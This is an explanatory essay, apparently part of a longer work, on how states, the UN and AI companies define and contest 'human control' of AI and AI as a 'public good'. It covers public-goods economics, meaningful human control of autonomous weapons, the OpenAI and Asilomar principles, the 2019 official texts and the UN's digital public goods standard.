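# Human control of AI and AI as a public good: how states and companies contest the principle

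## What "human control" and "public good" mean when applied to AI

Since the 2010s, governments, the United Nations and AI companies have put forward the principle that people must keep control of artificial intelligence and that its benefits must reach everyone. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, China's president, Xi Jinping (2026), called for measures to keep AI "always under human control" and said its development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". In *Built for broad benefit*, the chief executive and the chief scientist of the American company OpenAI, Altman and Pachocki (2026), wrote that powerful systems must stay "subject to human control" and said they did not want power in the hands of "a few companies, governments, or individuals".

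The two statements use the same words about control. They are also close on the public good, though Xi speaks of "international public goods" and the OpenAI statement refers to spreading benefits widely. "Public good" has an exact sense in economics and several looser ones in politics, and soldiers, managers and engineers each mean something different by "control". A government or company can therefore keep its promise in one sense and break it in another.

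### Public goods in economics

In 1954 the American economist Paul Samuelson published a theory of what he called "collective consumption goods". The article was two and a half pages long, as *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"* (2009) recounts, and it started a large literature on what economists now call public goods. One person's use of such a good leaves no less for others, a property called non-rivalry. The textbook definition adds a second property, non-excludability, which owes much to the economist Richard Musgrave. It means that once the good exists, keeping people from using it is impossible or too expensive to be worthwhile. A lighthouse beam has both properties, because one ship's use of the light leaves no less for other ships, and the keeper cannot hide it from a captain who has not paid.

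*Pure and Impure Public Goods* gives the orthodox account, in which a pure public good is equally available to every member of a community and one more user adds no cost. Few things fully meet this definition. It covers enjoyment that is "positive or negative", so a harmful thing that reaches everybody also counts as a public good.

Definitions of a public good differ on exclusion. On one account, shutting people out of a public good is inefficient. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a report for the United Nations University, instead defines a good as non-excludable when shutting people out is costly or impractical. Someone who reads an online encyclopedia takes nothing from its other readers, so keeping that person out would be wasteful, but it may still be cheap and easy to do. Political arguments about AI often confuse these two claims. A trained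 model can serve one more person at little cost, which is a reason to give that person access, but the model's owner can still refuse.

In 1977 the political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom combined the two properties in a table with four cells. Private goods and public goods were already familiar. James Buchanan had described the club good in 1965. Its members share it without using it up and can exclude outsiders. The Ostroms added the common-pool resource, which is hard to keep people from using and which each user depletes. The everyday examples in the table below come from Stinckwich and colleagues.

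| | Exclusion is easy | Exclusion is difficult or costly |
|---|---|---|
| Rival: one person's use leaves less for others | Private goods: food, cars. In AI: compute | Common-pool resources: fish stocks, groundwater. In AI: no clear case among the four parts |
| Non-rival: one person's use leaves as much for others | Club goods: cinemas, streaming services. In AI: paid access to a model; safety knowledge that a company keeps secret | Public goods: national defence, street lighting. In AI: model weights after release; published safety knowledge |

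The Ostroms regarded both properties as matters of degree, and a good can move from one cell of the table to another. Margaret McKean, in her version of the table, put television broadcasts among the pure public goods, while Stinckwich and colleagues put streaming services among the club goods. The programmes may be identical, but a streaming company can require a password and a traditional broadcaster could not. *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2022) reports that economists typically view the two properties as fixed features of a good. It argues that disputes over what belongs to the public sector begin with disputes over what type of good is at stake. For AI, the type of good has to be argued separately for each part of the technology.

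### Where the parts of AI fit

Compute, meaning the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models, is a private good in the economic sense, because a chip running one company's training job cannot run another's at the same time, and its owner can refuse access to anyone. This remains true when a state owns the compute, since users of a publicly funded data centre still have to wait their turn.

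Paid access to a model is a club good. The company keeps the model on its own machines, sells access by subscription or per request, and can close any account. One customer does not slow down another unless the machines are overloaded.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. When a developer publishes them, anyone can copy the file without leaving less for others, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Released weights are therefore close to a public good, though licences can exclude some users.

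Safety knowledge includes how to test a model for dangerous abilities and why a safeguard failed. Once published, it is the clearest public good of the four, and a global one, since its benefits cross borders. Like other public goods, it is prone to free-riding. A company that publishes its safety research bears the whole cost while its competitors use the results for free, so each company has a reason to wait for the others.

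Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Beyond Private or Public*, tried to put a number on how public a language model is. They call such models quasi-public goods and score them on three components:

- non-rivalry = q\* / (q\* + Q), where q\* is the load a model can carry before users get in one another's way and Q is the number of users it has;
- openness = 1 − E, where E is the degree to which the firm shuts people out;
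- net effect on outsiders = (X⁺ − X⁻) / (X⁺ + X⁻), where X⁺ and X⁻ are the model's good and bad side effects.

Their index is a weighted average of the three. With the three weighted equally and data from 2022 to 2024, the two model families with downloadable weights, Meta's Llama (0.77) and Alibaba's Qwen (0.63), scored highest, followed by Claude (0.54), Gemini (0.52) and ChatGPT (0.38). Those models are long out of date, and the scoring can be criticized on the economists' own terms. In an average, a high score for one property can make up for a low score for the other. Claude scored above 0.5 largely because it had spare capacity (0.98 for non-rivalry), although its maker could refuse access to anyone (0.30 for openness). Qwen scored only 0.30 for non-rivalry because Zhang and Zhang judged congestion by rate limits and by numbers of users or downloads, even though someone who runs a downloaded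 copy of Qwen on her own computer doesn't slow it down for anyone else.

The theory behind the index is more reliable than the scores. In Zhang and Zhang's model, a firm keeps closing its AI model (raising E) until the extra profit from doing so equals what it expects to lose in future users, technology and reputation. Because the firm doesn't count the benefits a more open model would bring to outsiders, it closes the model more than a planner trying to maximize everyone's welfare would. This gives governments an economic reason to pay for openness or require it.

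Even when a model's weights are open, not everyone can use them. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) point out in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that open models still need data and compute to be trained, adjusted and run, and that only a few organisations can currently supply these. They want publicly funded infrastructure alongside open weights. Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, makes a similar distinction in a foreword to the report by Stinckwich and colleagues, writing that "open" describes a system's licence, while "public good" describes who benefits. Someone who cannot obtain compute on the market can download the weights for free but cannot run the model unless it is small.

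### Looser meanings of "public good"

In political speech, "public good" often just means the public interest. In *AI in the Common Interest*, written around the start of 2023, Ramos and Mazzucato argue that governments should direct public money for AI "for the common good, not in the interest of the few". They propose regulation, conditions on public funding, and civil services that can build sensitive systems without depending on private firms. These proposals concern what AI is used for and who benefits, and they don't require AI to be non-rival or open to all. A diagnostic program that only one hospital can use may serve the public interest very well, while freely downloadable software for forging voices may harm it despite being non-rival and non-excludable.

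A second loose meaning of "public good" is the common heritage of humanity, which is a claim about ownership. In international law the phrase applies to the minerals of the deep seabed, which no state may claim and whose proceeds states are supposed to share. These minerals are rival, since a ton of nickel goes to one buyer, so heritage status does not depend on the two properties economists use to define a public good. Applied to AI, the argument would be that no firm or country should own models outright because they draw on the writing and knowledge of many peoples. Xi came close to this argument when he called AI an asset that "encapsulates humanity's collective wisdom", but he drew no conclusion about who should own it.

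The same speech also uses "public good" in a third sense, to mean something one state supplies to others. Xi described China as committed to "providing international public goods relating to AI", and announced training places and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. By the economic test, a training place is a private good, because a place one person takes is unavailable to others, and a system that a government offers to chosen countries is a club good. A storm warning broadcast to everyone is a public good within a country that has the system, but the supplying state can still decide who receives the system and whether to keep supplying it.

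The United Nations uses "digital public good" in yet another sense, to mean open software, data, content and AI that meet a nine-part standard. The standard includes legal and social requirements as well as open licensing.

These meanings lead to different duties. Someone who promises AI in the public interest must deliver a good outcome but may keep the system closed. The heritage claim would give everyone a share in the proceeds or a say over the resource. A supplier state must provide only what it has offered, and may stop when it chooses. Only the economic sense depends on whether anyone can exclude users.

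### What it means to be in control

Writers on AI usually use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer restrain a machine. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) noticed that these writers seldom define control. In the military, control means a commander's authority over subordinate units. In management it means making sure that staff carry out a strategy, and in engineering it means adjusting an input so that an output behaves as desired. Chin and colleagues wanted a definition that would also fit schools and governments, so they propose that being in control means being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them.

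The definition excludes results that would happen anyway, such as the sunrise, and results that depend on luck, such as winning a fair lottery. It also distinguishes an "entity", the person or group that sets the goal, from a "system", which is whatever the entity uses to reach it. The system may consist of machines, employees or rules, and it may include the entity itself. For example, a teacher is part of the system through which a class learns.

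In this view, control is people's ability to get things done, and power over machines is one of several means to it. Chin and colleagues give the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but stays hungry because he cannot cook. People can also lose control without any machine gaining it, if AI disrupts the institutions they rely on.

One of the four necessary conditions is that the entity can set goals and change them when they fail or no longer serve a purpose. A job applicant who hears nothing back can send more applications, or give up the search and retire early. Goals form a hierarchy, with ideals at the top, followed by long-term strategy, the plans that support it, and daily operations. An entity may be free to choose at one level while someone else decides at another.

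The system also needs a working control loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the heater on or off, and its next reading reflects the result. In a company, managers use reports from the shop floor to make decisions. The loop can break at any of the three points. A person with full authority to act lacks a working loop if they receive no information about what is going wrong, as does a person who sees everything but cannot intervene.

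Another condition is requisite variety, a term Chin and colleagues take from the 1956 work of W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics. It means that a system must have enough capacity to cope with whatever conditions it meets. A heating system lacks it if the heater manages a mild autumn but fails in a blizzard, or if the thermostat takes only one reading a year. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system could do from what it will do in operation, so a strong heater locked at half power counts as a weak one. AI can overwhelm a human institution by volume alone. Their examples include courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence and journals swamped with fake submissions. The time of judges and reviewers is like a common-pool resource in these cases, because it is limited and anyone can draw on it.

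The last condition is goal alignment, which matters whenever a system contains parts or people with goals of their own. A delivery company, for example, sets routes and offers bonuses but leaves the driving to its drivers. It stays in control as long as their goals fit its own where the two overlap. Drivers' unrelated goals, such as learning the guitar, do not matter. But the rules that keep drivers in line usually make them less able to deal with the unexpected, which reduces variety.

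Chin and colleagues argue that control is relative to who holds it and at what level. A delivery driver controls how the truck takes a corner, the company controls whether parcels arrive on time, and neither has the other's control. No one has absolute control, because goals can always fail and large undertakings always involve delegation. OpenAI's *Our principles* describes two possible futures, one in which "a small handful of companies" hold power and one in which people hold it in a decentralised way. OpenAI prefers the second, but both would count as human control, because companies consist of people. The phrase "human control" on its own rules out only the case in which no human sets the goals.

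Chin and colleagues let what counts as "attainable" and "reliable" depend on who sets the goal and on the circumstances. This is a weakness in the definition, because a town that has given up on running its own water supply may achieve all its remaining goals and appear to be in control. They address this by counting the loss of the ability to set goals in one field as a partial loss of control. Applying that test requires some record of what people wanted before they gave up those goals.

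### An invented case: the hospital and the triage tool

Suppose a hospital's emergency department rents an AI tool that gives each arriving patient an urgency score from one to five. A nurse sees the score and can change it. The model runs on a foreign company's computers, and the company's engineers can alter the model at any time. The company's home government can order it to suspend service to foreign customers.

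The nurse's goal is to get the sickest people in tonight's waiting room to a doctor first. She looks at a patient, compares what she sees with the score and corrects it if it is wrong, so her control loop is complete. Whether she has the requisite variety depends on how many patients arrive. She can check each patient when there are eight an hour, but with forty she will let most scores stand, and she will have the power to override them under the hospital's rules but hardly at all in practice. Her role is an example of human oversight, the legal term for a named person's duty and power to watch a particular AI system, override it or switch it off.

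The company's engineers have control at a higher level. If hospitals elsewhere complained of false alarms, the engineers might release an update that lowers the scores of young adults with chest pain. The nurse's screen would not show the change. She could correct one patient at a time, if she noticed, but the engineers would have changed the starting point for every patient in every hospital that rents the tool. The company's goal of a single product that suits most customers would then conflict with this hospital's goal of catching rare heart attacks. The hospital's managers could complain or cancel the contract, but they could not change the tool's aim themselves.

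The foreign government's control is cruder. It can decide whether the tool works at all, but it cannot see the waiting room or change individual scores. It can also use its control for purposes unrelated to medicine, such as applying pressure in a trade dispute.

People control this tool at the bedside, at least on quiet nights, and people also make the decisions at the company and in the foreign ministry. The tool would satisfy a law that required only that a person be able to override each score. But the hospital and the country it serves can neither choose the tool's goals nor keep it running, so they lack control of it even though no machine has taken control.

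How much a suspension would harm the hospital depends on whether it has another way to triage patients. Chin and colleagues say that an entity is in control of a particular goal if some system available to it would reliably achieve that goal. If the nurses can still sort patients by eye and with a paper protocol, the hospital can continue triage without the tool. If it cut nursing posts when the tool arrived, or if the nurses are out of practice, it loses the ability to triage as well. Chin and colleagues list both job cuts that assume AI will replace staff and the fading of human skills among the ways AI reduces people's control.

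In the Ostroms' table, the rented tool is a club good because another hospital would add little to the company's costs, and the company or its government can shut any hospital out. If the company had instead published the weights and the hospital ran them on its own servers, the foreign government could not suspend the tool and the engineers could not change it overnight. The hospital would have to pay for compute and for people who understand the system. If researchers later found that the model misses heart attacks in women, the company could publish a correction but could not withdraw the faulty copies. A company that gives up the power to exclude users therefore loses some of its own ability to intervene, while its customers gain some independence.

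### Control against open access

Human control and public good can conflict. Keeping a powerful AI system under control may require someone who can refuse people access, monitor how they use it and withdraw their access, while a public good requires that nobody be able to exclude others.

In August 2026, Altman said he worried both that AI might escape human control and that fear of this could lead people to hand control to a few. Some, he said, would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in...*, read the remark as aimed at Dario Amodei, who heads the rival company Anthropic and favours stronger regulation. Wheatley also noted that OpenAI keeps its own most powerful models closed. By the end of November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gave human control as a reason both to build AI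 and to limit it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that the proposal did not specify who would check compliance.

How far to restrict access depends on which danger is greater. If the main danger is a model that helps someone make a weapon, or that acts against people's interests by itself, the worst case is a copy nobody can withdraw, since one reckless user among millions may be enough to cause harm. If the main danger is concentrated power, the worst case is a gatekeeper who can change the model or switch it off for a whole country. Altman and Pachocki hold that a broad distribution of power is safer, which seems to favor openness. They plan to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI, an artificial general intelligence able to help with almost any task. That would spread the use of AI very widely, but if it came as an account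 on OpenAI's computers, it would still be a club good with the whole world as members, and the company would still decide who could log in.

One reply is that AI need not be entirely open or entirely closed. Stinckwich and colleagues interviewed and surveyed people from the UN system, governments, universities, civil society and business, and found that they regarded openness as a spectrum. Code, weights, training data and documentation can each be more or less open, and a developer can release them in stages. It can also offer sensitive parts through managed access, which lets approved users work with them under conditions. Under this approach, a government could pay for safety research and publish all of it, support the release of weights for small models, keep the weights of the most dangerous models closed, and offer time on public computers to universities and hospitals that could not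 afford their own.

This eases the conflict considerably, because much of what people want from AI does not depend on the riskiest parts. But someone must still manage access to the restricted parts, which again raises the question of who controls them. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, rejects degrees of openness in its definition for AI. A system is open source only if people may use, study, modify and share it, and have the components they need to do so. A strict rule like this makes it harder for a company to publish one harmless component and advertise the whole product as open. The parts also depend on one another. For example, a researcher who has the documentation but not the weights cannot test whether the documentation is accurate. Even sharing safety knowledge carries risk, because a precise account of how a safeguard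 fails helps both the people repairing it and anyone who wants to get round it.

As a middle option between renting the tool to the hospital and publishing the weights to the world, the company could deposit a tested copy of the model with the country's health ministry, on terms that forbid passing it on. An order from the foreign government would then stop the updates but leave the tool working, and strangers would still have no copy to misuse. The model would remain a club good. The ministry could run it without depending on the company, but would need the compute and staff to do so.

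## The first statements of the principle, 2013 to 2019

### "Meaningful human control" of weapons

The principle of human control took shape in a debate about weapons. In March 2013 a junior defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told the British parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". His ministry's 2011 doctrine note on unmanned aircraft had been less firm. It described letting an aircraft fire based on its own sensor data, without human approval, as "only a small technical step", and as "entirely legal" provided someone could show that the software applied the laws of war properly.

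*Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British group that works to limit harm from weapons, compared the two positions and found the minister's promise too easy to keep. A human sets some limits on the mission of even a fully autonomous weapon, so "human control" is always present in a thin sense. The group asked Britain to commit instead to "meaningful human control over individual attacks". The operator and the planners would need to know the target area, the mission's aims, the likely effects and why a particular object had been suggested as a target. A person would have to start the attack by a deliberate act, and the people who judged the information and carried out the attack would have to answer for the result.

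The phrase "individual attacks" limited how much a single decision could cover. One attack might hit several objects, but Article 36 held that control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each need fresh thought about the target and its surroundings. Some weapons, such as ship-mounted guns that shoot down incoming missiles, already fired automatically. Their defenders said the crew kept control by understanding the sensor and deciding where and for how long to switch it on. Article 36 replied that British doctrine did not specify how tight those limits had to be. Article 36 (2015) later added that control must involve more than a person pressing a button when a computer prompts them to.

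The phrase spread quickly and became less precise. Later in 2013 Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, told the Human Rights Council that people must "retain meaningful control over weapons of war". UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noticed that speakers were dropping the words "over individual attacks". Some now meant control over a whole weapon system, while others meant control over its critical functions. A state could accept one meaning and reject another.

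### The eleven guiding principles

Formal talks on autonomous weapons took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2020), states set up an expert group in 2016, and it met twice in 2019. The group was open to all the treaty's members, and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that observer states and campaign groups could also attend. Article 36 reported that, before the talks began, the British government conceded that "human control" still needed a working definition.

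In November 2019 the treaty's members adopted eleven guiding principles, none of which contains the words "meaningful human control". Under principle (b), "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained", because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Principle (c), the only one added in 2019, concerns "human-machine interaction", which "may take various forms" at various stages of a weapon's life. Tests that a programmer ran years before a battle might satisfy this principle. Only principle (d) uses the word "control", in the phrase "a responsible chain of human command and control", which armies say they already have.

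Several of the other principles apply to any weapon. The laws of war cover autonomous weapons (a), and states must review the legality of new weapons (e). States should also guard against hacking, theft and proliferation (f) and assess risks during development (g). They should consider how the technology might help them uphold the law (h), and they should not describe machines as if they were people (i) or hamper peaceful uses of AI (j). Under principle (k), the convention is an appropriate framework for the subject.

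In Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), Richard Moyes called principle (c) useful, but "only as a placeholder for more substantial work elsewhere". He also described a case the principles missed. An army might authorise a system with so much freedom of action that its commander is formally accountable for results he could not reasonably have foreseen or prevented.

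The principles created no new duties. States affirmed them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", as guidance for the group's further work. Principles (a) and (e) refer to law that already bound states. France and Germany presented the same eleven points as a political declaration, which raised their profile but did not change their content. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025) still recommended new binding rules.

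### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to work out what would make control meaningful. They started from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when a person is responsible for an ordinary action. Under this theory, the process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, and it must be the person's own. An agoraphobic who sees an injured stranger in the street but cannot make himself go out fails the first condition, because he accepts the reason to help but cannot act on it. Someone acting under brainwashing fails the second.

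Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then treated the machine as part of the process through which people act. This turns responsiveness into a condition they call tracking, under which the system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. They explain "respond" with an idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what would happen if the facts were different. Suppose a drone has to establish whether children are present at a target. It tracks their presence only if two things are true:

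- if children were present, the drone would register them;
- if no children were present, the drone would not register any.

One correct answer does not show that a system detects the relevant features. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies without a mistake but turned out to be using the snow behind the wolves. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Tracking also requires the system to act on what it detects, so the drone must hold fire if the children give the people in charge a reason to do so.

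The ownership test becomes a condition called tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly blame them for those effects. That person need not be present at the critical moment. Similarly, a drunk driver may be incapable of responsible choice when the crash happens, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

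Both conditions can fail in the same drone. Suppose its developers trained it almost entirely on daylight pictures, so at dusk it misses children it would have detected at noon. Tracking then fails at dusk, even if the drone tested well. The army could fit better sensors or use the drone only where there are no children, such as the open sea. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept the second kind of remedy, and suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists.

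Suppose the programmers know about the weakness but regard the use of the drone as the commander's business. The commander accepts that she is responsible but believes the drone's sensors work as well at dusk as at noon. Everyone acted in good faith, but tracing fails because no one person both knows about the weakness and accepts responsibility for the drone's use. Proper training for the commander would fix this. The drone would still be unable to detect children at dusk, but she would know not to fly it then.

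Both conditions for meaningful human control hold even if the commander cares only about winning and sends the drone into a village knowing that it cannot recognise children. The drone responds to her reasons, and she understands what she is doing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this kind of result. They regard such an attack as unlawful but deliberate, and say that meaningful human control is necessary for a system to be good but does not guarantee it.

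Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account also differs from that of the campaign group Article 36, which wanted a person to start every attack. The scholar Peter Asaro likewise insisted on a human decision close to the moment of firing. Mark Roorda argued that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures keep enough control without a person starting each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed with Roorda that people can exercise control from a distance, but they doubted that existing procedures were enough. Under their account, a general would have to judge, for example, whether a drone's software could resist tampering and whether her staff could switch the drone off in time. They agreed with the critics that a 2018 robot able to start attacks unsupervised on an ordinary battlefield would not be under meaningful human control.

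The account requires the system to track human reasons but leaves open whose. They could be those of the operator, the designer or the legislature. Two governments could therefore accept the definition and still disagree about whether a given drone meets it. The concept of meaningful human control also remains "relatively vague and contested" in law, according to *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025).

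### Promises of benefit: OpenAI and Asilomar

OpenAI was founded while diplomats were arguing over control. Its announcement of December 11, 2015 described it as a non-profit research company that would "build value for everyone rather than shareholders" (OpenAI, 2015). It would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Its backers, including Elon Musk and Sam Altman, committed $1 billion.

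One sentence of the announcement addressed both halves of the principle. OpenAI wrote that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills", which gives control to each person rather than to a state or a firm, and "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The second phrase appears in this form in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), published the same day, and in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), published a day later. On OpenAI's website the sentence now ends "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", without "safely". That word allowed OpenAI to hold something back if releasing it looked dangerous. The founders had therefore allowed for the conflict between control and open access from the first day, though they did not say who would judge what was safe.

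In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, brought researchers and company leaders together at Asilomar in California. The institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which came out of the meeting, has 23 points and treats control and benefit separately. The Human Control principle states that "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems" in order "to accomplish human-chosen objectives". The Shared Benefit principle states that "AI technologies should benefit and empower as many people as possible." Another principle is that AI's economic gains should "benefit all of humanity".

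The last of the 23 principles joins the two subjects. Under it, developers should build superintelligence only to serve ethical ideals that many people hold, and it should benefit everyone, not a single country or organisation. This rules out a selfish purpose but not a single developer, since one company could build superintelligence alone and say it was acting for everyone. A principle on "non-subversion" comes closer to the problem of concentrated power. Under it, whoever controls highly advanced AI should use that power to improve a society's civic processes and not to undermine them, but the principle includes no check on that person.

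GeekWire counted more than 800 early supporters, including Musk, Stephen Hawking and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Their signatures carried no legal duty.

OpenAI went further in its 2018 Charter, declaring that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to put someone else's interests before one's own. OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". It also promised to provide "public goods", by which it chiefly meant published research, which is a public good in the economic sense. But it expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns. It promised to make artificial general intelligence safe but did not mention human control.

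The Charter's most concrete promise was that OpenAI would stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Keeping this promise would have meant giving up a great deal, but OpenAI would decide which project qualified, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. The Charter gave outsiders no way to enforce the clause, and disputes over what became of OpenAI's promises later went to court.

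### Three official texts of 2019

In April and May 2019, public bodies in Europe, China and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, each published a general statement on AI. An expert group appointed by the European Commission released its guidelines on April 8, after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft, according to the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The OECD's *Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) followed on May 22 and was the first AI standard agreed between governments. By the OECD's count, 42 countries signed up, including six non-members. On May 25 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released the *Beijing AI Principles* (2019). Their backers included two leading universities and an industry league whose members included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for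 int'l cooperation* (2019).

| Text | Human control | Shared benefit | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group's guidelines | A human "in the loop", "on the loop" or "in command" | AI should benefit all people, including future generations | None: the Commission invited organisations to test a checklist |
| OECD Recommendation | Safeguards "such as capacity for human determination", as the context requires | "Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being" | None: a political commitment by 42 governments |
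| Beijing AI Principles | Better "controllability" of AI systems | AI should "benefit all humankind and the environment" | None: "proposed as an initiative" |

The European guidelines describe human control most precisely. *Human Agency and Oversight*, which reproduces the relevant chapter, lists three arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision the system makes. With a human on the loop, people can intervene while designing the system and monitor it in operation. With a human in command, a person oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its economic and social effects, and decides when and how to use it.

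In the previous section's invented hospital, the nurse who can correct each patient's urgency score is in the loop. The company's engineers, who design and monitor the tool, are on the loop. The hospital's managers are in command to the extent that they can decide not to use it. The guidelines left open which of these people a given system needed. They also said that in many cases human intervention in every decision was "neither possible nor desirable", a very different position from the one Article 36 had taken on weapons.

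The OECD's phrase, a "capacity for human determination", is looser. It could mean a right to appeal to an official after a loan is refused automatically, or simply an off switch. The Beijing text lists "controllability" alongside maturity, robustness and reliability as a quality that engineers should improve, but a system's controllability does not indicate who controls it.

The Beijing principles are the most specific on shared benefit. They encourage open AI platforms "to avoid data/platform monopolies", which addresses the power to shut others out. Neither the European nor the OECD wording on benefit mentions that power. A committee of experts advising the Chinese government repeated the point in June 2019, in a document available in English in DigiChina's *Translation*. The Beijing principles do not, however, require Baidu or Alibaba to open their platforms.

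### Why agreement came easily

These statements came from rival powers and competing companies, yet they barely conflict. *Ethics Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence*, a comparison by the German think tank cep, found no major difference between the European and OECD texts. The leaders of the G20, which includes both the United States and China, took up the OECD's principles the same year.

The way people chose the wording is part of the explanation. At Asilomar the organisers kept only principles that at least 90% of participants supported, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), which excluded divisive ones. People who disagreed with each other could still support some of the remaining principles. One was to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thought this meant preparing for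 the most capable AI possible. Dan Weld, another computer scientist, also agreed with the principle but worried that it would distract people from job losses and terrorism.

The official texts of 2019 also left open the questions on which states and companies had most to lose. They did not specify which person or body should control AI, or who should own the models and the computers that run them. A government that wanted AI under its own command could therefore sign the same text as one that feared that outcome. Endorsing the texts did not require anyone to give up a weapon, a patent or market share.

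Article 36's 2013 proposal supports this explanation, because it specified who must exercise control and over what, and would have ruled out some weapons. Britain, which had already promised human control in general terms, answered that existing law was enough. It was the only one of 26 states to say so, according to International Business Times' *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. In 2019 states were able to agree on eleven principles that omitted Article 36's central phrase.

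Loose wording can still be useful if lawmakers later make it exact. The European Commission (2019) only invited companies and public authorities to try out the experts' checklist. From 2021 the EU's legislators worked on turning human oversight into a legal duty, so they had to specify who was bound by it.

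## Digital public goods as a test for AI systems, from 2019

The statements of 2019 promised that AI would benefit everyone but gave no way to check whether a particular system did. That June, a United Nations panel proposed sharing what it called digital public goods. The proposal led to a checklist for deciding which products qualify, and it has been very hard for AI systems to pass.

### From a UN panel to nine requirements

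António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, set up the High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation in July 2018. The panel's report recommended that an alliance involving the UN "create a platform for sharing digital public goods", a passage later quoted by OpenMined, a privacy-technology project. Norway, Sierra Leone, the UN children's agency UNICEF and iSPIRT, an Indian think tank, started the Digital Public Goods Alliance in late 2019. Kenya, Kazakhstan and other new members brought its membership to 60 in November 2026, according to the Digital Public Goods Alliance (2026).

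Guterres published a Roadmap for Digital Cooperation in June 2020. According to *Digital public goods*, an article on opensource.com, the UN definition covers open-source software, open data, open AI models, open standards and open content that comply with privacy and other laws and "do no harm". Unlike the economic definition, it excludes harmful products, even if people can copy them freely.

The Alliance turned the definition into a standard with nine requirements, which it calls indicators, down from 51 in an earlier version. Stinckwich and colleagues list the nine as follows.

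| Indicator | What the applicant must show |
|---|---|
| Relevance | The product helps to advance the UN's Sustainable Development Goals |
| Open licence | Software has a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative; content has a Creative Commons licence |
| Clear ownership | Documents state who owns the product |
| Platform independence | Any closed component it depends on has a working open alternative |
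| Documentation | Documents describe the source code, uses or functions |
| Data extraction | Users can move non-personal data in and out in a non-proprietary format |
| Privacy and law | The design complies with privacy law and other applicable laws |
| Standards | The design follows open standards and best practices |
| No harm by design | The developers have anticipated harm and taken steps to prevent it |

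Only two indicators, the open licence and platform independence, directly concern whether people can be excluded from using a product. The others cover whether it is lawful, useful and usable by people who did not develop it.

Applying is voluntary for developers. The Digital Public Goods Alliance can refuse a product or remove it from the registry, and approval lasts one year before a new review. The review covers only what the Alliance's *Digital Public Goods Standard* calls "the design of the core solution", not how a particular ministry or hospital uses the product.

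Despite these limits, the approach has worked for ordinary software. In a 2026 pilot study of 18 software products, the Digital Public Goods Alliance found 244 deployments in 103 countries, about three-quarters of them in low- and lower-middle-income countries. Nearly 40% of the deployments were still pilots or being set up.

### Why AI fits badly

The UN's definition included AI models from the beginning, but the Alliance built its checks around software and data. Stinckwich and colleagues identify three differences between AI and other software that cause problems, starting with training data. The author of a record-keeping program can publish all its code, but an AI developer may not know who owns the texts or images a model learned from, or may have trained it on patient records that no one may legally publish. Outsiders still need to know about the data, because most clinical datasets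 come from a few wealthy settings, chiefly the United States and China, and diagnostic tools trained on them work less well where diseases and patients differ. A hospital in Malawi cannot judge that risk without knowing whose records the developer used.

Unlike the code of ordinary software, an AI system's code also reveals little about what the system will do. A programmer can read the code of a payroll program and work out how it calculates tax. The code of a neural network shows how the machine multiplies and adds numbers, but its answers depend on the weights, which nobody can read like a set of rules. Reviewers therefore need the weights, the test data and a record of the training as well as the code.

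Harm also tends to arise when people use a system, often long after its release. Developers may test a chatbot on farming questions, and someone else may later adapt it to advise on drug doses. A review of the core design would miss that harm, and the developers may never learn of the new use, because users of an open product don't have to report what they do with it.

### The 2025 revision

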